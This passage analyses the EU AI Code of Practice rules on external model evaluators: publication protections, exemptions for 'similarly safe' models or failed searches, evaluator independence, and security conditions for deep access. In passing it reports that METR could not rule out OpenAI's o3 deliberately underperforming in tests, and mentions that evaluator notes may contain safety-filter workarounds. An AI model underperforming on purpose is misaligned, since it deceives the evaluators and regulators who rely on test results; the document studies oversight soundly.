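Now suppose the developer asks for four more months because the technique might also work on its next model. The researchers reply that the new filter has fixed the problem and offer to leave out the exact prompts. The measure has no procedure for settling this disagreement. If the researchers publish on 16 March, they can argue that the developer's procedure had to include the 30-day limit. The developer can argue that this was an exceptional case, and that the researchers broke the fifth condition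 by publishing early and so lost their protection.

The developer could also wait until the team's access expires and then reject its next application. The team would find it hard to prove retaliation, especially if the developer had received many applications.

The team would be in an even weaker position if the developer had rejected it at the start. Measure 3.5 does not require signatories to give reasons, answer by a deadline or offer an appeal. The team could still use the published criteria to show that it had met them, and it could write to the AI Office. The think tank interface has called for the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators. Accreditation would give rejected applicants independent evidence of their competence, but would not by itself entitle them to access.

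It is also unclear how many evaluators are "adequate". The measure uses the plural, so one is presumably too few, and the number has to suit each risk. Five security firms would not be adequate for a model that also poses biological risks if none of them had expertise in biology. The signatory decides first, but the AI Office could disagree, since the European Commission has said its enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

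### How strong is the protection?

Published legal analysis of this undertaking is hard to find, but researchers proposed something similar before the Code existed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on AI companies to make two commitments to researchers who test models in good faith and in the public interest. A legal safe harbour would protect them from legal action if they followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical one would stop companies from closing their accounts.

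Measure 3.5 covers both kinds of protection, but probably for fewer people, because the 2024 proposal was not limited to evaluators whom a company had selected. The proposal's most important condition was that companies should not decide at their "sole discretion" whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic did at the time. The Code improves on the good-faith test by replacing it with five conditions that are more specific. But it doesn't appoint a neutral party to decide whether an evaluator has met them, and one condition is to follow a procedure written by the company.

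*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests the evaluation agreement could specify which activities are protected and when the protection ends. Without these terms, evaluators may test less or soften their conclusions for fear of legal trouble. Measure 3.5 leaves some of these details open. For example, if a team mishandles user data in one test, it is unclear whether the developer could sue over an unrelated finding.

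The same paper considers full editorial control a minimum requirement for independence. Developers have not always offered it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference or suppression. The Code requires evaluators to be free from the signatory's control when they reach their conclusions, and it limits delays. It does not expressly prevent a signatory from asking for changes to a paper during the 30 days.

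An access agreement could fill these gaps, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers have substantial leverage when negotiating evaluation terms. A university team that wants a helpful-only version of a model can hardly get it from anyone but the developer. If a signatory imposed a six-month publication ban in every agreement, it would conflict with Measure 3.5, and the AI Office could object. It is much less certain that a researcher who had signed the agreement could rely on the measure in court.

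## When may a signatory release a model without an outside evaluation?

Appendix 3.5 lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The signatory decides whether either exemption applies without the AI Office's prior approval, but it must justify the decision in its Model Report.

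### What counts as a safe reference model

Under Appendix 2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a model can become a safe reference model if it was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or if it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

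The first route admits models that outsiders never tested to the Code's standards. For example, OpenAI's o3 meets the date requirement, even though METR could not rule out that the model had underperformed in tests. The route has no end date, but it becomes less useful as models improve, because a new flagship model is unlikely to be as weak as one from mid-2025. It could still cover small, cheap models for years.

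A signatory can assume it knows its own models well enough. It can assume the same about another company's model only if it has everything it needs to assess that model fully, including the weights. Downloading an open model would probably not be enough, since its developer may have said little about how it was trained.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose of the exemption using Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little left to do for them. Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, calls the exemption "pretty broad ranging". But it may not help when the models launch simultaneously. If the developer sends the full Opus report 15 business days late, as the Code sometimes allows, Opus could not be a reference model on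 launch day because its report would not yet be on file.

### The three tests of similarity

A model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if it passes all three of these tests:

1. The signatory has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario from those of the reference model.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
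3. The signatory knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The signatory compares one version of each model, one risk at a time, so a new programming model might be exempt from outside testing for biological risks but not for cyber risks.

Refusals could distort the comparison, since a heavily safeguarded model may score low on a virology test even if it is more capable in the subject than its predecessor. But the benchmarks must comply with Measure 3.2, which refers to the rules on elicitation in Appendix 3, so the signatory should get past the refusals before it compares scores.

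The signatory must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. Suppose two models each answer about half of 300 questions correctly. If we treat their results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about eight points, so a new model could score two points below the reference model and still be more capable. A cautious signatory would use more questions or require a clearly lower score. The Code does not say how wide the safety margin should be, and a less cautious signatory could cite the words "negligible margin of error" to justify treating a slightly higher score as a tie.

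If a model passes the tests, the signatory does not have to arrange outside evaluation before release, give outsiders free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes further and lets the developer run lighter evaluations of its own for the risks in question. The developer would still watch for unexpected abilities and fully assess every other risk.

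### When a reference model loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model was more dangerous than its developer thought, the signatory has six months to either find another reference model for each model that relied on it or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped, including the outside evaluation.

A developer may retire a model before the six months end, so outsiders may never test it. This could happen if the developer releases the model in March, its reference model loses its status in April, and the developer retires the new model in September. But the six months do not suspend the signatory's other duties. If the same evidence suggests that the new model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory must act without waiting for the deadline.

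### Can small gains add up?

Suppose a reference model scores 40% on a virology test, and each new model scores two points higher than the last, a gain the signatory considers minor. If each model serves as the reference for the next, the tenth new model will score 60%, and none of the ten will have had an outside evaluation.

There is a good argument from the text that the Code does not allow such a chain. A model released after the Code can become a reference model only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Appendix 2 describes outside evaluation and the other skipped steps as exempted parts of that process, and the signatory must complete those parts if the reference model loses its status. On this reading, an exempt model has not completed the process and cannot serve as the next reference. Every comparison would have to go back to a fully assessed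 model or one from before the Code, so the gains could not build up unnoticed.

A signatory could argue that it has done everything the Code requires, because Appendix 3.5 excuses similarly safe models from outside evaluation. The drafters did not expressly rule out this reading, and METR's template repeats the criteria without resolving the question. The stricter reading fits the chapter's purpose better, but it would help if the AI Office confirmed it.

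The duty to update Model Reports every six months would not interrupt a series of models released without outside evaluation, because it applies to a signatory's most capable models but exempts any that is similarly safe for every identified risk.

An earlier version of the exemption seems to have been narrower. The third draft of the Code referred to "safely derived models", and in an older METR template based on that draft, the exemption covered minor modifications of a model the developer had already assessed. Under the final text, a model trained from scratch can qualify if it passes the three tests.

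### When a search finds nobody

The second exemption applies if the signatory fails to appoint an adequately qualified evaluator despite "early search efforts" and despite promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such efforts. During the drafting, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

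A signatory that finds no outside evaluator must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, if it considers a score of 60% on a hacking test too dangerous and normally sets its limit at 50% to leave a safety margin, it might lower the limit to 45% when no outsider has checked the result. The Code does not specify the size of the adjustment, so a signatory could mention the uncertainty without making any adjustment.

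Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to justify the lack of an outside evaluation in its Model Report, but only "if no independent external evaluator was involved". Read literally, the measure would not require a developer that hired a cybersecurity firm but found no biology evaluator to explain the gap in biology. The AI Office could still notice the gap from the list of evaluators and ask about it.

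The explanation may also arrive late, because an interim Model Report does not have to contain it.

### A calendar for one release

Suppose a developer opens a public call on Monday 4 January 2027, takes two weeks to choose evaluators and sign agreements, and takes one week to consider their findings. The Code does not set a length for either step. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Business days | Dates | Step |
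|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 4–29 January | Public call is open |
| 21–30 | 1–12 February | Developer selects evaluators and signs agreements |
| 31–50 | 15 February–12 March | Evaluators test the model |
| 46 | 8 March | Last day to confirm the Framework, if it is not yet in place |
| 51 | 15 March | Last day to give the AI Office a Framework confirmed on day 46 |
| 51–55 | 15–19 March | Developer considers the findings and decides whether to release |
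| 56 | 22 March | Release; Model Report due |
| 71 | 12 April | Last day for the full report, if the developer may send it late |

The sequence takes 11 weeks from opening the call to releasing the model. A developer that releases a model every four weeks would have to run almost three of these sequences at once.

The developer can save time by searching for evaluators in advance, because only the testing requires a nearly finished model. With evaluators already under contract for each risk, it needs about five weeks for testing and its own decision. That is still longer than its release cycle, so it would need to start testing one model before releasing the previous one.

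For comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the longest continuous access each company gave an outside evaluator before release. That access lasted two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for xAI's Grok 4.

A bug fix that leaves the developer's safety case intact needs neither exemption. For a new model that is no more dangerous than the last fully assessed one, the developer would run the benchmarks and write a justification for each risk. A model with a substantial increase in hacking ability would need an outside cyber evaluation before release, even if that delayed the launch. A developer with 13 releases a year might arrange full outside evaluations for two or three of them.

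### Could a developer make its own search fail?

In the calendar above, a developer can release its model sooner if its search for an evaluator fails. If it runs its own tests while the call is open and no suitable evaluator applies, it can spend a week deciding and then release the model on 8 February, six weeks earlier than if it had found one.

A developer could discourage applicants by opening the call a month before launch, which would leave no time for testing, but the word "early" should rule this out. The developer also has to offer adequate access and time, so a call that offers evaluators only five days with the public API is not really a search for the evaluation that Appendix 3.5 requires.

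Contract terms are a harder problem. An evaluator who needs confidential information counts as qualified only if they agree to protect it. A developer could therefore offer a very broad confidentiality agreement that evaluators refuse to sign, then report that it had found nobody qualified. This would be a strained reading of the Code, because someone can agree to keep trade secrets without accepting, say, a permanent ban on publication. Low pay could also lead evaluators to refuse, with the same result.

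To judge whether a search for evaluators really failed or was set up to fail, the AI Office would need to see the call for evaluators, the terms offered and the reasons candidates gave for declining. The Code does not list these documents, but the AI Office could request them under the duty to record key decisions. It would help if the AI Office announced that it would request them whenever a signatory relied on a failed search.

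### Are there enough evaluators?

The main argument for the exemptions is that qualified evaluators are scarce and a strict rule would create a queue. Suppose ten developers each release six models a year, and each model needs a separate 20-day evaluation for each of the four specified risks. That makes 240 evaluations a year. A team working back to back can complete about 12, so the developers would need 20 teams. If the first exemption covers all but two of each developer's releases, seven teams are enough, and they can spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous.

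This is a good reason for the first exemption, as long as signatories make the comparisons honestly. It is a weaker excuse for a large developer that claims it could not find an evaluator. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5, although some may not meet the Code's standard of independence. Their work covered subjects including biology, cyber attacks and deceptive behaviour by the model. None of the descriptions mentions the manipulation of large populations, so a developer's claim that it found no evaluator may be more believable for that risk.

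A signatory can also look beyond its usual contractors to the AI Office's Network of Evaluators. The European Commission says the network consists of people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. Members are not necessarily qualified, but a signatory that never contacted the network would struggle to show that it had searched properly.

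Soder and Oueslati accept that the field is young, but see this as a reason to make outside assessment the default, because new organisations will enter the market if they can count on demand. If exemptions are easy to get, the shortage of evaluators used to justify them could last longer.

### Known uses of the exemptions

Public evidence of signatories using either exemption is hard to find, partly because of the Code's rules. As CSET pointed out, signatories have to publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than others already on the market. A developer that relies on the first exemption therefore may not have to publish one. A developer that looks for an evaluator and fails to find one may still have to publish a summary, but the summary does not have to mention the search. A public call for evaluators would be public evidence of a search, but signatories can search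 in other ways.

The European Commission promised that until 2 August 2026 the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented their commitments as acting in good faith. A signatory that skipped an outside evaluation in the Code's first year therefore may not have used an exemption. Since then, signatories have needed one of the two exemptions to skip an outside evaluation.

### What small companies may ask for

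Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", have no separate exemption. They may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them arrange outside evaluations before release and evaluator access afterwards. They could ask for introductions to evaluators or for computing power, for example, but the AI Office does not have to provide either. These companies may also give less detail in their Model Reports where their size and capacity require it.

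appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* argued that, despite the concessions in the third draft, the safety chapter would still demand significant money and staff, which would make compliance harder for European developers. It wanted the AI Office to assess the continuing costs and simplify the process. Soder and Oueslati expected small developers to gain from mandatory assessments, because they depend more on outside expertise than large companies, which can hire their own specialists, and a bigger market would bring prices down. That benefit will take time to arrive. Until it does, a small company that cannot find an evaluator, and gets no help from the AI Office, has to rely on the failed-search exemption on the same terms as Google or OpenAI.

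## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator?

Anyone who tests a model for a signatory before release must be "adequately qualified" under Appendix 3.5 and as independent of the signatory as the chapter's glossary requires. The signatory judges whether an evaluator meets both requirements when it appoints them, and the AI Office can review that judgement later. The Code does not include a way to score evaluators on qualifications or independence, but the AI Office proposed one for both in July 2026.

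### Expertise

Appendix 3.5 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires external evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk in question, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also meet conditions on information security and confidentiality.

Appendix 3.4 lists qualifications that indicate expertise. The list applies to outside evaluators too, because they must follow the whole of Appendix 3. Any one of these can count:

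- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is very new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with transferable knowledge.

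These indicators are not conclusive. Someone who spent ten years in a government biodefence laboratory but published nothing because the work was secret could qualify through work experience. A virologist with a new doctorate who has never tested a model would meet the first indicator but lack the model evaluation experience that Appendix 3.5 requires.

Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so under Appendix 3.4 the team as a whole must have them. An organisation can pair a virologist who has never used an API with an engineer who knows no biology. A signatory could probably also appoint two organisations that each supply one kind of knowledge, if they worked as one team, although Appendix 3.5 describes evaluators who have both.

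The requirement is looser after release. Measure 3.5 requires "independent external evaluators" but does not repeat the words "adequately qualified", and signatories write their own selection criteria. A signatory could admit a promising team with little experience, as long as the team was independent.

### Independence

The glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries or associates. It does not explain the three kinds of dependence. In ordinary language, an evaluator would depend on a developer financially if it needed the developer's money, operationally if it could not work without the developer's staff or systems, and in its management if the developer chose its directors.

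The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The word "including" makes these measures a minimum, so an evaluator with no conflict of interest policy would not meet the requirement, even if it takes no money from developers.

The definition covers an evaluator's ties to the signatory and its affiliates, but not to rival developers. The rule for the AI Act's scientific panel is broader. In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) required candidates to show they were independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they applied and throughout their term.

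The Code also does not specify how far back past ties count, whereas a 12-month rule applies to experts the Commission appoints. The Future of Life Institute (2026) called even the draft criteria for those experts relevant but narrow, and recommended strengthening them.

### Can an evaluator take the developer's money?

The definition rules out dependence, but an evaluator can accept a fee without depending on it. The Code describes signatories as "appointing" and "engaging" outside evaluators. A paid evaluator's independence depends on how much it would lose if the developer stopped paying.

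Suppose an evaluator has an annual income of €2 million. If €100,000 (5%) comes from one signatory, the evaluator could lose that customer and carry on. If €1.2 million (60%) comes from the signatory, a critical report could cost the evaluator more than half its income, and it would be hard to call it free of financial dependence even if its contract guaranteed full editorial control. The Code sets no limit between these two shares.

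Another evaluator might earn 18% of its income from each of five developers. It could survive the loss of any one of them, so it would probably pass the test for each signatory separately. But 90% of its income would come from the industry it tests, and a harsh report on one developer might deter the other four from hiring it. The glossary's definition does not cover this kind of dependence.

Free computing power for the evaluation itself cannot count as financial dependence, because Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory to provide it. If it did count, signatories would disqualify their own evaluators by following the appendix. The same is true of free access after release. Free credits for an evaluator's other research could create dependence, because an organisation that ran all its experiments on a developer's credits would have to stop work if the developer withdrew them.

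The terms of payment matter as well as the amount. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, rejects any payment or reward that depends on the findings. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. This would exclude a firm that charges little for a model evaluation but sells the same developer an expensive security service. Both conditions would also suit evaluators who work outside the company. A developer that pays a fixed fee in advance can withhold little from the evaluator afterwards except the next contract.

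The prospect of future work is harder to deal with, and it affects even evaluators who accept no money. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. A literal reading of "operational dependence" is probably wrong. None of the organisations that exist to test frontier models can do their job without access, so that reading could exclude them all and leave signatories with almost nobody to appoint. A signatory could reduce the pressure by agreeing to several evaluations in advance, with no right to cancel because of the results.

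Money from the developer's shareholders is the hardest case. Suppose an investor with a large stake in a signatory funds a charity, and the charity pays most of an evaluator's costs. The evaluator depends on the investor, who is neither the signatory nor its subsidiary. The investor might be an "associate", but the glossary does not define the word. In accounting, an associate is usually a company over which another company has significant influence, so the term would not describe an individual shareholder.

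On a literal reading, then, this evaluator has no financial dependence on the signatory. This is unsatisfactory because a donor who would lose money from a delayed release has much the same interest in the findings as the developer. The AI Office could reasonably treat a conflict of interest policy as "suitable" only if it covers major donors and requires the evaluator to disclose those donors' stakes.

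A complete ban on such donors would probably exclude a good part of the existing field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the members of the AI Evaluator Forum as substantially tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations, and staff who move between the two. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do not depend on such donors, though they may face political pressure.

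### Three real organisations

The AI Evaluator Forum has its own independence standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. AEF-1 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The Code's test is stricter on this point, since a company can depend on a customer that does not control it.

Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 checklist has large gaps. For example, it covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with cases from three organisations. These cases may not have been evaluations under Appendix 3.5, but they show how the Code's definition might apply.

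One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this case. Another staff member left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

Neither case makes METR financially dependent on a developer, because neither concerns METR's own income. The difficulty is the requirement for a suitable conflict of interest policy. Someone who hopes to join a company has a reason not to annoy it, and disclosure lets readers discount the findings but doesn't remove that reason. For a Code evaluation, METR could solve the problem by taking the person off the team. The case of the former OpenAI employee is harder to judge, because inside knowledge can make an evaluator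 better at the job, and the risk of bias depends on how recently the person left and whether they kept any shares.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, produced a report on mental health. One co-author had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists the same person as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce evaluated. The consulting had ended, so it does not show current dependence on OpenAI. But people who helped a developer assess a model may be reluctant to find that the assessment missed something.

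This case also shows how the requirements for qualification and independence can conflict. A signatory that needs an evaluator to test for harmful manipulation would want an expert on AI persuasion, and such experts are likely to have worked for a developer. Transluce could have kept this person's expertise and reduced the conflict of interest by having them advise on test design while others interpreted the results.

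In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Under the Code's definition, Anthropic's investment would not stop Goodfire from evaluating an OpenAI model, because Anthropic is not a subsidiary or associate of OpenAI. AEF-1 would also allow the arrangement, but would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

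An evaluator might be too harsh on a developer if a rival has invested in it, or too lenient if the developer itself has. OpenAI can avoid an overly harsh evaluator by choosing another. The public is less able to protect itself from bias, especially if two developers each fund the firm that tests the other and both firms become lenient. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would matter directly if Goodfire tested an Anthropic model. A small stake that Anthropic had already paid for might not create dependence, but a young company hoping for more money from the same investor would struggle to prove its independence.

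According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosing conflicts and removing conflicted evaluators from the team work reasonably well for financial conflicts, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who believes that all frontier models are dangerous, or that regulation will ruin the industry, can pass every check for financial conflicts. One practical safeguard, recommended in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, is to appoint evaluators with different views.

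### The AI Office's scoring system

On 12 June 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on these questions and gave them nine days to apply. The European Commission asked applicants for experience in high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, a record of leading work on the governance of such evaluations, or both. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July.

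At a workshop, the AI Office presented a proposal to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It published a report on the workshop on 21 October. In its summary, the European Commission described the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the report.

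The participants had an interest in the outcome. The AI Office chose them partly for their experience, so it will presumably score some of the organisations that advised it. Experienced evaluators know what good testing requires, but they would also benefit from criteria that reward a long track record and treat ties to developers leniently.

The report presents the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. It is not law and does not amend the Code. A signatory could appoint an evaluator with a poor score and argue that the evaluator still meets the Code's definition. But the AI Office is responsible for assessing whether developers comply with the AI Act, so most signatories will probably prefer an evaluator who scores well. Signatories may not be able to calculate the score themselves, because the AI Office has committed to communicating only "(parts of)" the scoring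 system.

Scores also fit the Code's wording poorly. The glossary requires "no" dependence, whereas a score measures degrees of it. An evaluator must be both qualified and independent, so strong expertise in biology cannot make up for heavy reliance on the developer's money. If a system simply added the two scores, an evaluator with nine points out of ten for expertise and two for independence would rank above one with five for each. To follow the Code, the system needs a separate minimum score for independence.

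### Who decides?

The signatory chooses its evaluators without asking the AI Office for approval. If it appoints at least one before release, Measure 7.4 requires it to explain the choice in its Model Report "based on the qualification criteria". The three criteria, in Appendix 3.5, cover expertise, information security and confidentiality. The independence requirement comes from the glossary, not from these criteria.

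Read literally, Measure 7.4 would let a signatory describe an evaluator's doctorates without disclosing that the signatory supplies half of the evaluator's income. A careful signatory would report both qualifications and financial ties, since it has to appoint an evaluator who is qualified and independent. The AI Office can also ask for the fee, the contract and the conflict of interest policy under the duty to record key decisions. Asking every signatory to include these details from the start would save time.

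If the AI Office decides after reading the Model Report that an evaluator was not independent, the model will usually already be on the market without the outside evaluation that the Code requires. The signatory could not then easily rely on the failed-search exemption unless it had also made a proper early search for other candidates. It would be safer for both sides if the signatory spoke informally with the AI Office before appointing the evaluator.

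### The Network of Evaluators and accreditation

The AI Office's Network of Evaluators might be a source of suitable candidates. According to the European Commission, it brings together research institutions, industry and public bodies to improve the scientific methods for evaluating general-purpose models. More than 70 organisations attended the December 2024 workshop that shaped the network, according to the Commission's invitation to the next workshop.

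The network is useful for finding evaluators, but membership proves very little about them, so a signatory would still have to check each one's expertise and independence.

Soder and Oueslati proposed in March 2025 that the AI Office add an accreditation scheme to the network, with standards for competence, independence and organisational integrity. An evaluator would prove its credentials once instead of persuading each developer. Signatories would know in advance that the AI Office accepted their choice of evaluator, and would find it harder to dismiss an accredited critic as unqualified.

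There are two good arguments for caution about accreditation. It could go out of date quickly, because an evaluator's independence can change with a single contract or job offer, and the expertise needed depends on the risk being evaluated. The AI Office's small staff would also have to vet evaluators, and the Office might be reluctant to admit later that it had accredited a poor one. A scheme could address the first problem by accrediting organisations for particular risks and requiring a new declaration of interests before each evaluation.

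The AI Office has not decided on such a scheme, but it is considering something similar for embedded evaluators. In a call for participants on 27 November 2026, the European Commission asked what role public qualification tiers could play and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade evaluators.

### Would strict criteria shut out newcomers?

New evaluators need experience to get access to frontier models, but they can't gain that experience without access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools, and that their work is concentrated in well-resourced places. Researchers from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. Scoring evaluators strictly on past evaluations could make this worse, because developers would keep returning to the few organisations that already score well.

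Strict rules on independence would be less of an obstacle to newcomers than the criteria for experience. A university group that has never worked with a developer has no past contracts, job offers or shares to explain, whereas an established evaluator may have many.

The Code gives evaluators who lack experience testing models some ways to gain it. They can apply for free access to released models under Measure 3.5, where signatories may set lower requirements. They can publish a new evaluation method after trying it on models with downloadable weights, which they can test without a developer's permission. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity can also join a team experienced in testing models. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office and the member states to help with competitions, grants and other funding, and to consider expanding governments' own capacity to evaluate models.

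Confidential work makes it harder to compare old and new evaluators. In its November call, the AI Office asks how to take account of work that evaluators cannot publish. Ignoring this work would be unfair to people who have done excellent tests under confidentiality agreements, but giving it full credit would favour those with the closest relationships to developers, and outsiders could not check its quality. The AI Office could read some of the confidential reports or ask a former client about the evaluator's work, although a developer's praise for an evaluator it hired is weak evidence.

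Very strict criteria could also reduce outside testing. If only four organisations qualified to test for harmful manipulation and all four were busy, a signatory could use the failed-search exemption and release its model with no outside evaluation for that risk. A less experienced team might have found a problem, though a weak test that finds nothing can give false reassurance. The AI Office could reduce both dangers by keeping strict independence requirements and letting newer teams qualify if they work with an experienced partner.

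## What security and confidentiality conditions may a signatory impose?

A signatory may require outside evaluators to have appropriate information security, promise to protect any commercial secrets they need to see, and pass background checks if they could access the model's weights. The signatory must also add its own security measures when it gives unusually deep access. These conditions protect the model, but a signatory could also use them to keep evaluators away from it.

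### The conditions in the Code

Before release, evaluators need "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" under Appendix 3.5. They must also have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, "if they need access to such information". The chapter by Samwald and colleagues does not explain the two kinds of protocol, but presumably internal protocols cover the evaluator's own staff, accounts and devices, and external ones cover the exchange of files with the developer and others.

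"Appropriate" protocols are only those that are suitable and necessary, so they should match what the evaluator will hold. A team that sends prompts to an API needs secure accounts and secure storage for dangerous answers, but not facilities to protect model weights it will never receive. A signatory might prefer a team certified under ISO 27001, a common international standard for information security, but a small team with only API access can usually find less expensive ways to show that it is careful.

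The rules for experts who work for the regulator are slightly easier for small teams to meet than the Code's. They have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission checks whether an expert "has in place or has access to" security protocols, so a university group could use another organisation's facilities. The Code mentions only protocols "in place", although a signatory that lends a team a locked-down computer supplies much of the protection itself.

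Signatories have little official guidance on what security and confidentiality conditions they may impose. The European Commission's summary of the AI Office's scoring proposal covers expertise, evaluation skills and independence, but not security.

For deeper access, Appendix 3.4 tells signatories to take into account the risks to the model's security and to "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". This suggests that a signatory should first try to make the access safe, and refuse it only if that fails. In the earlier biology example, the developer that refused to share activations should have considered letting the laboratory analyse them on the developer's own machines.

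After release, security measures may differ for each type of access. Any customer can use the released version, so a signatory would struggle to justify holding evaluators to much more than its ordinary terms of service. Raw chains of thought need more protection because rivals could train models on them, and a helpful-only version needs the most protection.

### When may a signatory run background checks?

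Appendix 3.5 requires adequate access "without prejudice to Appendix 4.4, point (1)". Point (1) calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage access to them. The phrase "without prejudice to" leaves this requirement intact, so an evaluator cannot argue that the duty to give adequate access overrides the check.

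The phrase does not entitle a signatory to vet everyone. An evaluator who sends prompts through an API or receives activations through a well-designed interface cannot read or change the weights, but someone with a login to the servers that store them might be able to.

The chapter's security duties last until the developer makes the model's weights publicly downloadable or securely deletes them, so the weights of a model sold only through an API can remain "unreleased" for years after launch.

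It is less clear whether an unpaid evaluator is a "contractor". But the cross-reference would have very little effect if point (1) did not apply to outside evaluators, so the AI Office would probably read the word broadly.

A signatory can often avoid the checks because Measure 6.2 lets it replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, such as an arrangement that gives evaluators no access to the weights. This could save a lot of time, since a check will take longer than the evaluation if it lasts six weeks and starts only when the model is ready for testing. EU data protection law also restricts companies' use of criminal records.

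The chapter's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so a signatory would have little justification for demanding extensive vetting of evaluators before they test it.

### What could go wrong?

The worst outcome is theft of the weights, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy or update its safeguards. The Code expects signatories to protect against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Few small research organisations could resist such a group, so an evaluator that stored the weights could become the easiest target.

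Charnock and colleagues warn that, even without a full copy of a model, access to its activations and gradients makes the model easier to reverse-engineer and could help an attacker recover some of its parameters.

Evaluators also produce dangerous information. Their notes may contain a working method for getting around a safety filter, a dataset for training a model not to refuse requests, or details about specific pathogens. Evaluators who test models for several companies may carry one developer's methods to another without copying any files, because they remember how the first solved a problem.

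The danger of a helpful-only version is misuse, even if the evaluator is well-intentioned. A criminal who steals the evaluator's password gets unrestricted help with a cyber attack.

### Deep access without handing over the weights

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways, and can combine them.

| Method | How it works | What it protects | What it costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
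| Secure room | Evaluators work at the developer's premises on its computers, sometimes with an escort | Weights, internal reports and transcripts | Travel, fixed hours, limited use of their own tools, less privacy |
| Developer-hosted or supplied hardware | Evaluators connect to a locked-down machine or borrow one | Weights and helpful-only versions | Delays in installing software; the developer may be able to see the tests |
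| Restricted interface | Evaluators send prompts or code and receive only agreed kinds of output | Weights, which stay on the developer's servers | Only supported methods work, and limits on output slow the tests |
| Confidential computing | Special hardware isolates data while a program uses it and can prove which program is running | Weights and, with the right set-up, the evaluator's tests | Specialist skills, slower computation, more coordination |

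A restricted interface can allow quite deep tests if the developer designs it for evaluators. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the interface limits downloads to one gigabyte a day. A thief would need 1,000 days to extract the weights. But if the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations per token, the activations for one token take up two megabytes. The same limit would then let evaluators download activations for only 500 tokens a day, about a page of text.

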